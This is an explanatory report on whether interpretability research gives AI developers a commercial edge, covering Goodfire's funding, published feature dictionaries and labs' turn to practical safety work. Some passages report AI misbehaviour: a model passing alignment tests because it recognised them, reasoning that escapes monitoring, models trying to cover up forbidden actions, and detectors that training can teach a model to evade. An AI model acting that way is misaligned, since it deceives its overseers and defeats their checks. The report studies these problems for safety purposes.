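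A more recent study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), is a little more favourable. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the fine-tuned models. A developer always has the original version of its own model, so it can use this method more easily than an outsider.

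Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer that relied only on the model's lower test scores would think the knowledge was gone. However, other researchers had already shown that a little retraining can bring such knowledge back, so a careful developer could have found the problem without examining the model's internals.

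After the talks that The Information reported, OpenAI gave Goodfire an assignment inside the company. OpenAI evidently thought the help might be worth having, but the assignment doesn't show that OpenAI found faults any faster. If a developer can hire a vendor for this skill, its rivals can too, unless one of them buys the vendor or signs an exclusive contract.

### Customers who need explanations

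Amodei stressed this edge most, but it has the least evidence behind it. A convincing case would be a bank that chose one developer's model over a rival's because only the first came with an internal explanation. A VentureBeat guide for business readers on Anthropic's research describes a financial institution that has to explain a refused loan, but the example is hypothetical.

Real banks have little legal reason to behave like the imagined one, since they can comply with the law without looking inside a model. A developer might still win customers, such as hospitals, that want more assurance than the law requires. It would then have to show that its explanations are correct, since a language model can already produce plausible ones at no extra charge.

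### Findings that changed an architecture

The largest competitive advantage from understanding models would be a more capable model. Evidence of this would be a design change that engineers made because of something they saw inside a network, that beats the old design with the same amount of compute, and that still helps in large models. Several examples partly meet this standard, and the oldest is also the most commercial.

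Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus described edge detectors in an image classifier in 2014. Their pictures of the network's internals also revealed faults. Some first-layer filters had learned nothing useful, and the second layer showed artefacts because the network sampled the image too coarsely. After they made the filters smaller and the sampling finer, the share of images whose correct label was missing from the network's top five predictions fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. Zeiler founded Clarifai, which won the 2013 ImageNet contest for image classifiers with an error rate of 11.7%. A year later Google won with 6.7%, using a much deeper network called InceptionV1.

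The most commonly cited example is the induction head, which Anthropic's researchers described in 2021 and 2022. Induction heads are parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Mrs".

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used a copying task modelled on induction heads to test model designs. They wanted a substitute for attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones and so needs a lot of computation on long texts. The main candidates were state space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead. Attention scored 100% on the copying task, while one leading state space model scored 36%. The researchers added components that store a token and compare it with later ones,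 and the new design, H3, scored 100%. A small language model that combined H3 with two attention layers predicted text slightly better than an ordinary one of the same size.

This research was later used in products. Mamba, a 2023 successor, passed a version of the same test, and IBM built Mamba layers into its Granite 4.0 models in October 2025. IBM says the design can cut memory use by more than 70% when a model handles long inputs from several users. The architecture of Evo 2, the DNA model that Goodfire examined, also descends from this research.

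It is hard to say how much interpretability contributed to H3 and Mamba. Researchers had used recall tests for years before anyone described induction heads, and H3's designers also used one of those older tests. Much of Mamba's speed comes from code written carefully for graphics chips. Anthropic funded the discovery of induction heads, but Stanford's researchers and IBM put it to use, so the case is a poor precedent for a developer hoping for a unique advantage.

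OpenAI has also built a finding into its models. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues noticed that language models give a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are, probably because each attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention even when nothing in the text is relevant. Discarding those tokens to save memory ruined the model's output, but keeping just four of them let it run on texts of millions of tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have a built-in adjustment that lets a head attend to nothing.

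Developers have made much larger gains with methods that don't depend on knowing what a model's features or neurons represent. In 2022 DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes, fitted curves to the results and concluded that developers were using too little data. Its Chinchilla model then outperformed a model four times its size that had been trained with about as much computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers had raised a model's score on a mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%.

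The public record may understate what interpretability has contributed, since a developer that used it to improve a model would have good reason to keep quiet. But developers have the same reason to keep quiet about improvements from data and reinforcement learning, so the comparison is probably roughly right for the past. It may not hold in the future if AI agents make it much easier to study a network's internals.

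### Cammarata's essay on readable networks

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on single neurons too early. He works at Goodfire and used to work at OpenAI, where he helped find some of the best-known examples of confusing neurons. Superposition became the standard explanation for these neurons, but Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the evidence.

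One neuron in InceptionV1, which won the ImageNet competition in 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata says it was detecting a V shape that the two share, according to Newsroom America's report on the essay (2026). Other neurons seem to respond to more things gradually during training. One in a language model first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would think the combination was arbitrary.

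Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he says 99–100% were in the new version. He tentatively estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He warns that this figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

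Some researchers were ecstatic about the paper, and one called it the most important AI paper of the year. But Chris Potts of Stanford said it amounted to little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a list of what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how the neurons produce an answer together.

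Goodfire published measurements in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, divided into "experts" of which only some process each token. Their main results were:

- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the active experts made the model's prediction loss only 2.9% worse.
- A language model that had read a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. The comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy.
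- When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the loss in performance that could be recovered.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the test of weak activations to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person who read one neuron's description every second would need 79 hours to get through a single token of the largest model. The study also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out an expert that is always active, and that the figure is about 18% with that expert included. It has not yet tested Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one job.

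Other evidence supports part of the claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and one of the Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

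OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the company's talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. He may have wanted safer models, better ones or both.

If Cammarata is right, developers could study a new model without first training a dictionary for it. Interpretability would then be more useful but also less exclusive, because anyone with access to a model's weights could do it. The advantage would go to whoever has the best models to study. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading developers knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on their unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of them to transfer. Trained tools would also keep some of their value, because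 in Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons picked without any training usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

According to Cammarata's essay, engineers changed architectures to help deep layers learn, and the networks became easier to read by accident, so understanding followed from better architectures rather than leading to them. By contrast, when OpenAI deliberately made small models readable by forcing most of their weights to zero, the models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. If a layer is hard to read because it is learning badly, as Cammarata thinks happened in InceptionV1, engineers may be able to find design faults with little effort by looking for unreadable layers. Zeiler and Fergus used their pictures in much this way, but nobody has reported doing it with a frontier model.

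### Whether a better understanding speeds up the race

If understanding models gave developers a competitive edge, they would fund interpretability research to make their models better, which would solve the problem of paying for it. It could also bring dangerous models closer. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, supported the research but warned that people who came to understand AI systems well might also learn how to make them much more capable.

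A common reply is that the effect is tiny compared with that of the many engineers who try to improve models directly. The architectural examples mostly support this so far, but the reply is hard to reconcile with telling investors that understanding models will make them much better. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, writing a few weeks after Soares, thought there was no general answer, because some findings help with safety far more than with capability and others do the reverse.

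Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, which suggests a rough way to judge a particular finding. Suppose the finding brings a reliable test for hidden aims forward by six months and dangerous models forward by one. Interpretability gains five months on the models, so by this measure the finding is worth having, but everyone else preparing for those models, from security engineers to legislators, loses a month. If the numbers were reversed, the finding would do harm even if it were excellent interpretability research. Nobody can reliably estimate either number in advance, and a company that sells better models will be tempted to assume that the finding speeds up dangerous models only slightly.

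### What to ask a developer

An investor should distinguish the value of a finding from the competitive edge it gives. Suppose a developer spends $40 million a year on interpretability, and one discovery cuts its running costs by $10 million a month. Over a year it saves $120 million, three times what the research cost. If rivals copy the discovery after three months, only $30 million of that saving is an advantage over them, less than the developer spent on the research. The investor could ask how long rivals took to match the developer's last few discoveries, and what would stop them from matching the next.

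If a developer says that understanding its models improves its safeguards, it could show what they cost per million requests at a fixed rate of missed attacks and false alarms. If it claims a better architecture, it could compare the new design with the old one at more than one size, with equal spending on training. It could also show what its engineers would have tried next if they had not looked inside the model. If it says that explanations win customers, it could name a contract that requires them.

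Claims about debugging are the easiest to exaggerate, because teams remember the faults they found in clever ways. An investor could ask for a list of the developer's last ten serious faults, with how each was found, how long the repair took and whether anyone had tried an ordinary test first. A business customer has less reason to care which developer is ahead. It could ask the developer to explain twenty of the model's decisions, predict from each explanation how the decision would change if one fact in the case were different, and then run the model to check the predictions.

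## Deciding whether to publish interpretability tools or keep them private

Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Goodfire have all given away interpretability tools that were expensive to make, even though a developer has a reason to keep a discovery private if rivals can copy it within months. These companies have also kept a lot private, and a release can be less useful than it sounds if it depends on something unreleased.

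### What an outsider can do with each kind of release

| What the company releases | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Paper | Learn the method and rebuild it at full cost |
| Code | Run the method on any model whose weights are available |
| Feature dictionary | Study or steer one particular model without training a dictionary |
| Feature labels | Search the dictionary for a concept by name |
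| Model weights | Compute activations, train probes and dictionaries, and retrain the model |
| Training data | Trace a behaviour to examples and test what happens without them |

A feature dictionary is of little use without the model's weights, because it takes the model's activations as input. If Anthropic published its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, outsiders couldn't run them on any text. But the files would hint at the model's size, because each feature's direction has as many numbers as the model's list of activations for a token. Templeton and colleagues withheld the model's size, and left the units off some of their graphs, because the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons".

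The Olmo study shows why open training data is useful. With only the finished model, Goodfire could have found that it refused too few harmful requests. Ai2 also publishes versions saved during training, which let Goodfire establish that preference training had weakened the refusals; the preference pairs, which let it trace part of the fault to individual examples; and the training recipes, which let it retrain the model with those examples changed. Leon Bergen, one of Goodfire's researchers, said the team "didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed".

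The same openness made public the stories of flatulent characters killing fish. Ai2 is a non-profit and can accept that. A company that sells models would also have to consider complaints about copyright and privacy, so few such companies are likely to follow Ai2's example.

### What companies have released

Google has been the most open with its dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with separate versions for the models trained to chat. The CC BY 4.0 licence allows commercial use with credit. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team released the collection even though it had made basic research on such tools a lower priority. In August 2026, Google's *Gemma Scope* page still offered both this collection and the original one for Gemma 2.

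In January 2025, Goodfire released dictionaries for one layer each of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The larger dictionary is under Meta's Llama 3.3 licence, which allows most commercial use but requires the largest internet companies to ask Meta's permission. Before the release, Goodfire removed features it considered harmful. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 30% of features were removed for the smaller model and 3.5% for the larger. Those figures include features that were never active, so the number of harmful ones is unclear. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which came from the public chat logs Goodfire had used for training. Safety researchers can request the full set of features by email.

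Goodfire's model card directed users to Ember for the feature labels. After Ember closed, the dictionaries were still free to download, but users had to get labels elsewhere. Neuronpedia, a site where anyone can browse the features of open models, announced in its *fall update* that it had added Goodfire's larger dictionary with its own automatically generated labels. A cheap language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote at least some of them. One label, "measurement and version updates", wouldn't help an engineer much.

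In April 2025 Goodfire also released two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Few independent researchers can run a model that large, so Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* came with databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly. The company's page on Hugging Face still listed the Llama and R1 dictionaries in September 2026. Its newest dictionary for a language model was from August 2025, and Goodfire now sells its tools through Silico.

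Anthropic shares methods but not its dictionaries for Claude. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), it released code that draws a partial diagram of the features leading from a prompt to an answer. The code works on open models such as Gemma 2 2B, using tools that Google had trained for the first Gemma Scope, and people can explore the diagrams on Neuronpedia. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, later announced a joint article by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two non-commercial groups, along with more open tools.

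The main Chinese release came from Alibaba's Qwen team in May 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. The licence is Qwen's own, and a caution on the model card forbids using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities" and gives the project's owner the final say on what this means. A shop that steers a Qwen chatbot to sell more shoes might be breaking this rule, so a firm should get written permission before building a product on these dictionaries.

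### What a dictionary costs to make

Dictionaries take a lot of compute to train because they have far more features than the model has activations, need a great deal of text, and cover only one layer each, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Most published figures are for small models. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports that one layer of a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 116 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. One layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 352 hours with the same text, so the compute needed depends heavily on the set-up.

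If computing time grows in proportion to the model's size, one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 4,800 to 16,400 chip-hours. *FADE* (2025), a study of feature descriptions, assumes a price of $1 per hour for such chips, so the layer would cost about $4,800 to $16,400.

Labelling the features costs extra. Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* has about 65,000 features, judging by its 4.3-gigabyte file. Jedryszek and Crook's tests of protein features cost about 20 cents per feature with a strong language model, and at that price labelling would cost about $13,000. Labelling also requires finding the passages that activate each feature. *FADE* reports 4,920 GPU-hours for this across all its experiments, though a more efficient program would need far fewer. Excluding salaries and failed attempts, a labelled dictionary for one layer might therefore cost $18,000 to $34,000,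 or much less with a cheap labelling model.

That is a small sum for a company but a large one for a doctoral student. The training alone would probably use more computing than all of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), whose reported experiments took 1,000 to 1,200 hours on H200s. H200s are about three times as fast as A100s.

Covering all 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter model would cost $380,000 to $1.3 million at the same rate. A developer can save money by running the model once and storing the activations from every layer, but they take up a lot of space. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to make Gemma Scope 2. At $20 per terabyte per month, a typical list price for cloud storage, that would cost $2.2 million a month. University groups are unlikely to repeat this work, but they can use Gemma Scope 2 because anyone can download it.

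### The case for openness

Open tools let other researchers check a result. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare directly. Shared code and dictionaries make such differences easier to find. Lan and colleagues argue that the lack of a standard way to audit experiments keeps interpretability out of uses such as medical AI.

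Outside tests can also hurt sales. AuditBench got disappointing results with Goodfire's open dictionary, which might discourage customers. They could not have learned of those results if the tool had been private, and a vendor might prefer that. But a release is also cheap advertising. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* ends by inviting readers who want dictionaries for their own models to get in touch.

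### Help to rivals and attackers

Alibaba's release is good evidence that dictionaries can help a developer improve its models. Qwen models sometimes slip into another language mid-answer. The Qwen team penalised the features for the unwanted language during fine-tuning, which cut these slips by more than half in most tests. The method also worked on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which both have open dictionaries.

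The team also dealt with endless repetition, which occurs so rarely that ordinary reinforcement learning seldom corrects it. They steered one attempt in each group of attempts at a task towards repetition, so that training could penalise it. Steering often damages a model's writing, but that didn't matter here because the model was learning to avoid the steered output. According to *Qwen-Scope*, repetition fell much further than with ordinary training in all three models tested, while scores on general tests were mixed. A rival could copy these useful repairs, but they are not a large advance in what the models can do.

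Publishing a dictionary gives people little new ability to remove a model's safeguards. Someone could use it to find the feature for refusal and turn it down, but they would also need the model's weights. Anyone with the weights can already compute a direction for refusal from a few harmful and harmless prompts, or train the refusals away. Removing features from the dictionary also gives little protection, because Goodfire's chat logs and Meta's weights are both public and a determined person could train a replacement with nothing removed. McGrath and colleagues doubted that open dictionaries for the models of the time would meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons.

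Publishing a detector calls for more caution than publishing a feature dictionary, because a model trained against a published detector, even by accident, may learn to evade it. A company can reduce this risk by publishing how the detector works and how well it performs while keeping the trained probe and its examples private. Outsiders couldn't run Google's or Anthropic's misuse probes anyway without access to Gemini's or Claude's activations.

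### The 2023 debate and what followed

Researchers debated whether to publish interpretability work in 2023, after the H3 architecture had drawn on the discovery of induction heads. *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, a LessWrong post by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, proposed that researchers first show a few trusted people the findings most likely to help build more capable models, and publish the rest widely. They thought probes carried little risk, and worried more about basic insights into how networks work, which could lead to new architectures. They advised caution when in doubt because nobody can take back a publication.

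One commenter replied that the many engineers improving models directly mattered far more than interpretability research. Another answered that the research looked harmless only because it didn't work very well yet. Anyone who understood a network well enough to rewrite it by hand could probably also improve it. If so, the field's harmless record is weak evidence of how risky its future successes will be.

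A third view was that interpretability tools, like cars, improve through thousands of small changes by the people who use them, and secrecy would prevent this. The commenter who argued this would accept models arriving six months sooner if everyone could look inside them fairly easily. That trade is reasonable only if the tools are good enough to find dangerous faults and people use them to do so.

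Chan later wrote, in a discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, that as far as he knew no advance inspired by interpretability had lasted as models grew, but that this didn't justify publishing everything, since a single exception could matter a great deal. His first point is harder to defend now that IBM sells models with Mamba layers, which descend from H3. Potts also argues, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, that studies of attention have led to many fundamental improvements. He offers this as a defence of the field, but it also supports those who worried about publishing.

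Companies have since settled on a compromise shaped more by business interests than by Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal. They publish their methods, and dictionaries for models whose weights are already public, but keep the dictionaries for their best models private. This protects their most valuable products, but a basic insight into how networks work can spread just as quickly from a paper about a small open model. Outsiders also have to practise on weaker models without knowing whether what they learn applies to the strongest ones.

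### Questions to settle before a release

A company or funder can avoid most of the trouble by answering a few questions while the work is still private:

- What should an outsider be able to check? A claim about a model's features needs the dictionary and the code, and a claim about the cause of a fault usually needs the training data too.
- What could a rival or attacker do with the release that they can't do already? If they could rebuild the tool in a month for $20,000, keeping it secret gains very little.
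- Would the tool stop working if developers trained against it? If so, the company could lend it to outside auditors under an agreement and publish only the method and the results.
- Who can see the parts that stay private? An email address for requests is a start, but outsiders also need to know who decides, on what grounds and how quickly.
- Does the licence permit the uses the company wants to encourage, including commercial ones? The answer depends partly on the licence of the underlying model.
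- What happens when the product closes? A vendor could promise to publish its feature labels at that point, when they no longer earn it anything.

A funder should specify in the contract, before the research starts, what will be published and what can stay private. A company has much more reason to keep a finding private once it turns out to be valuable.

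## Judging whether commercial funding draws research away from safety

Goodfire, the best-funded company in the field, has raised about $207 million since 2024. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture-capital firm, describes the first two rounds, and Goodfire announced the third.

| Date | Event | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Raised $7M | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Not given |
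| April 2025 | Raised $50M | Menlo Ventures | $200M |
| February 2026 | Raised $150M | B Capital | $1.25B |
| Summer 2026 | Talks about a sale to OpenAI | None | Over $5B |

Anthropic joined Goodfire's April 2025 funding round, its first direct investment in another company, according to Contrary Research. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei said Anthropic considered reverse-engineering neural networks "among the best bets" for making them understandable and steerable. The Information reported that OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for more than four times its February valuation. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That could mean more valuable to safety or to its shareholders, and the founders may have had both in mind.

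Neither Goodfire's funding announcements nor Contrary Research's profile gives a revenue figure, but the profile lists prices for Ember, the steering service that Goodfire has since closed. Customers paid $1.90 per million tokens for the larger model, and each organisation could use at most 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer constantly running at this limit would have paid about $50,000 a year, so Goodfire would have needed a thousand such customers to earn back its April 2025 round in a year. Ember's traffic nearly tripled each month in mid-2025, but the investors who put in $150 million the following February must have been paying for something other than Ember's income.

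Other start-ups in the field are much smaller. Contrary Research describes Tilde, which raised $8 million and moved from controlling models to making interpretability tools cheaper to train; Reticular, which studies protein models; and Wisent, which sells guardrails and had raised at most £500,000 by August 2025. The descriptions don't mention hidden aims in models.

At least one earlier company, Conjecture, left interpretability. It started in London in 2022 with private investors' money and published some of the first work on using sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. Within about a year it had turned to building AI systems that imitate human reasoning closely enough that people can follow it, also with the aim of making AI safe.

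Philanthropic and public funders work on a smaller scale. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety research, set aside about $40 million for a call for proposals covering 21 research areas, only some of them in interpretability. The British government's Alignment Project began that July with £15 million, also for a wide range of safety work. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a project that lets university researchers examine the internals of large open models. These are only examples, but Goodfire's February round was more than twice their combined size.

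The funding is also large relative to the number of people in the field. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people worked full-time on applying interpretability to concrete safety problems. If each person cost $500,000 a year including computing (a guess), the February round could have funded 60 people for five years. Goodfire's choice of problems therefore matters a good deal to the field.

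### What would count as drift

Commercial money harms safety research if it causes work on safety-critical problems to stop, or prevents it from starting. It isn't enough that the money pays for a lot of other work. Suppose that 100 people study interpretability, that 30 of them work on detecting hidden aims, and that investors then pay for another 200 jobs:

| | All researchers | Working on hidden aims | Share |
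|---|---|---|---|
| Before the investment | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| After, if most new staff come from other fields | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| After, if many new staff come from safety groups | 300 | 20 | 7% |

The share falls steeply in both cases, but in the second row more people work on hidden aims than before. Safety can therefore become a small part of the field without anything being lost.

So it matters where the staff come from and what they would otherwise have done. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire founders Eric Ho and Dan Balsam left a recruitment software company in 2023 because they thought that reducing the risks of AI was the most important problem to work on. Another founder, Tom McGrath, had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team and would presumably have stayed in the field anyway. Goodfire says that other staff left start-ups, non-profits and academic careers.

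The work of Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq is the best single case for comparing the same research before and after a move to a venture-funded company. At Apollo Research, which philanthropic grants had helped to start, they were trying to split a network's weights into parts that each do one job. They continued this work after moving to Goodfire. SiliconANGLE describes a 2025 version of the method, which finds the parts that matter for an answer by removing some and checking whether the output changes. Goodfire published a further paper on it in May 2026. It is hard to imagine a customer asking for this research, so Goodfire's investors seem to have paid for a long-term project that began on grants. One team is limited evidence, though, and people whose projects ended when they changed jobs would be much harder to notice.

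Besides hiring, there are several signs of drift that an outsider could look for:

- **Topics.** The number of studies on concealment falls, not just their share.
- **Publication.** A company keeps private a method that independent auditors need.
- **Models.** Researchers concentrate on the models that customers run, such as protein models, and neglect the most capable general ones.
- **Dropped problems.** A line of safety research ends soon after a funding round, and nobody gives a scientific reason.

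The evidence from Goodfire's choice of models is mixed. It has worked on DNA models, which have no obvious bearing on hidden aims. It has also worked on Ai2's Olmo models, whose open data make faults easier to trace, but these are well behind the frontier. Its arrangement with OpenAI gives it access to the internals of far stronger models. Few grant-funded groups have had such access, so commercial standing may help a company study the models that matter most for safety.

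### A count of Goodfire's research

Goodfire listed 36 pieces of research on its website from September 2024 to June 2026. It labelled 20 "fundamental" and 15 "applied", and left one unlabelled. Applied work made up 5 of the 16 items from 2025 and 8 of the 18 from the first half of 2026. The share rose, as a critic of commercial funding would expect, but with so few items the rise could easily be chance.

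Goodfire's "applied" and "fundamental" labels are a poor guide to which research concerns safety. Three items directly concern a model that conceals something, and Goodfire files all of them under applied research. Two are on evaluation awareness, and the third, *Reasoning Theater*, uses probes to detect written reasoning that is only for show. *Features as Rewards*, the hallucination study that revived the argument about training on a detector, is under fundamental research.

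Sorting the titles by subject is more informative:

| Subject | September 2024 to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment by models | 0 | 3 |
| Other unwanted behaviour | 1 | 4 |
| Biology and materials | 2 | 3 |
| Steering, feature dictionaries and filters for users | 4 | 0 |
| How networks work in general | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

Goodfire's research seems to have moved toward safety. Its work on unwanted behaviour increased, and all three studies of concealment came out within five months of its largest funding round. But three studies are very few, and one researcher, Santiago Aranguri, was an author of two of them, so the count might have been one if he had taken another job.

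The count has worse problems than its size. A short post counts as much as a project that took a year, and one paper appears twice because Goodfire listed a summary of it separately. Someone else might sort the titles differently, since general work on how networks represent concepts might turn out to be essential for finding hidden aims. The list also ends before the talks with OpenAI and the autumn's work on detecting models that cheat at tasks.

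The list's most serious limitation is that it contains only what Goodfire published. If customers' projects were taking up the researchers' time, much of that work would be confidential, and the list wouldn't show which papers the researchers would otherwise have written. There is also no period before the funding to compare with, since Goodfire raised its first $7 million a month before the first item appeared. The count does show that Goodfire kept publishing on safety after taking investors' money, but it can't show how the company's staff spend their time.

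### The turn to practical work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The clearest turn towards practical work took place at Google DeepMind, which is not funded by venture capital. Nanda, Smith and colleagues there announced in December 2025 that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. This counts against the idea that venture capital is pushing the field towards practical work, because that push should be weakest at labs without it.

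Their main reasons were scientific. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to turn any activation into a readable form. The researchers improved the standard scores for autoencoders but learned little from this about what the tool was good for. They learned more from trying to use it, and it performed poorly both for probes and for making models forget things. Nanda, Smith and colleagues add that rapid progress in AI had brought new problems and opportunities. They now want every project to have a "proxy task", a measurable job that stands in for the real goal.

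Their main example comes from Anthropic. The rate of misbehaviour in its usual alignment tests dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction representing awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. According to a summary of a talk by Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, simple steering worked better here than more complicated methods.

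This was practical work, done with a cheap tool and to a deadline before a product release. The model behaved well because it detected that it was being observed, which is exactly the kind of problem that safety researchers worry about. Critics of commercial funding therefore have to show that research has shifted away from safety, not only that it has become more practical.

Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how networks work, but over the past year has moved to research that should help with safety soon. One reason is that models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, do more of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A second reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried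 to cover up forbidden actions, so somebody has to find out what they were "thinking" at the time. The team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of faults, alongside some basic science.

Both teams are subject to commercial influence, since Google and Anthropic sell AI models and pay these researchers. A horizon of 6 to 18 months would suit a company that releases new models every few months, and researchers would be unlikely to blame their employer when explaining their priorities in public. But pressure from customers poorly explains why Anthropic's team moved closer to studying concealment. DeepMind's reasons are also credible because outside researchers got similarly disappointing results from sparse autoencoders.

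Oddly, Goodfire, the venture-funded company, seems to have kept more of the old ambition than either of the big developers' teams. It still publishes general studies of how networks represent and compute things, and Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable is among the most ambitious in the field. Venture funding may partly explain this. Venture investors make most of their money from a few enormous successes, so they can accept, or even prefer, a project that will probably fail but would change the industry if it worked. Goodfire can afford basic research while it has $150 million in the bank, but investors may be less patient when it needs another round and they ask about sales.

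### Measurement as a cause of drift

Research can also drift because of how people judge it, whoever is paying. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh argues that people judge interpretability research by two standards, whether researchers have learned something true about a model and whether a safety score has improved. Examining a model's internals takes extra work, but under the second standard it has to compete with methods that skip that work. The projects that survive are then the ones that beat a simple baseline, which may not be the ones that taught researchers the most.

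His example is Anthropic's autoencoder that describes activations in words. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the tool may describe thoughts that the model never had. It could score well on a benchmark and still mislead its users about the model.

A commenter on DeepMind's announcement objected more broadly that the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to justify in advance. He argued that neither Newton nor Darwin could have explained how their work would change the world within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, so people who think modest steps can succeed should usually take them.

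The first commenter is right about some discoveries, but DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders shows the risk of working without a test of usefulness. For many months, capable researchers improved a score without knowing what it meant. They would have found out sooner with such a test, and it needn't decide everything a team does.

Commercial work makes yogesh's worry more serious. A paying customer judges research by its results, as a benchmark does, but more strictly, because the customer has no use for a method that fails in an interesting way. Rakuten needed a filter that found phone numbers. If fine-tuning a small language model had been cheaper and equally accurate, Rakuten would have had no reason to pay for one that used activations, however much the researchers might have learned from it.

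### What customers can teach researchers

Goodfire co-founder Ho responded to this concern before the company existed. In a December 2023 LessWrong post quoted by Contrary Research, he argued that for-profit organisations could grow much faster than non-profits and would draw on "a different pool of resources". He also expected start-ups working on short-term safety problems to become equipped to deal with long-term ones, even without intending to. In its February announcement, Goodfire added that customers provide "empirical feedback from working on real models and applications".

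The point about resources has held up well. The investors in Goodfire's last round would very probably not have given $150 million to safety charities instead. Goodfire's funding has also helped people outside the company. In November 2024, more than 200 researchers in 15 countries used its tools at a hackathon, where some worked on detecting attacks and removing hazardous behaviour from models.

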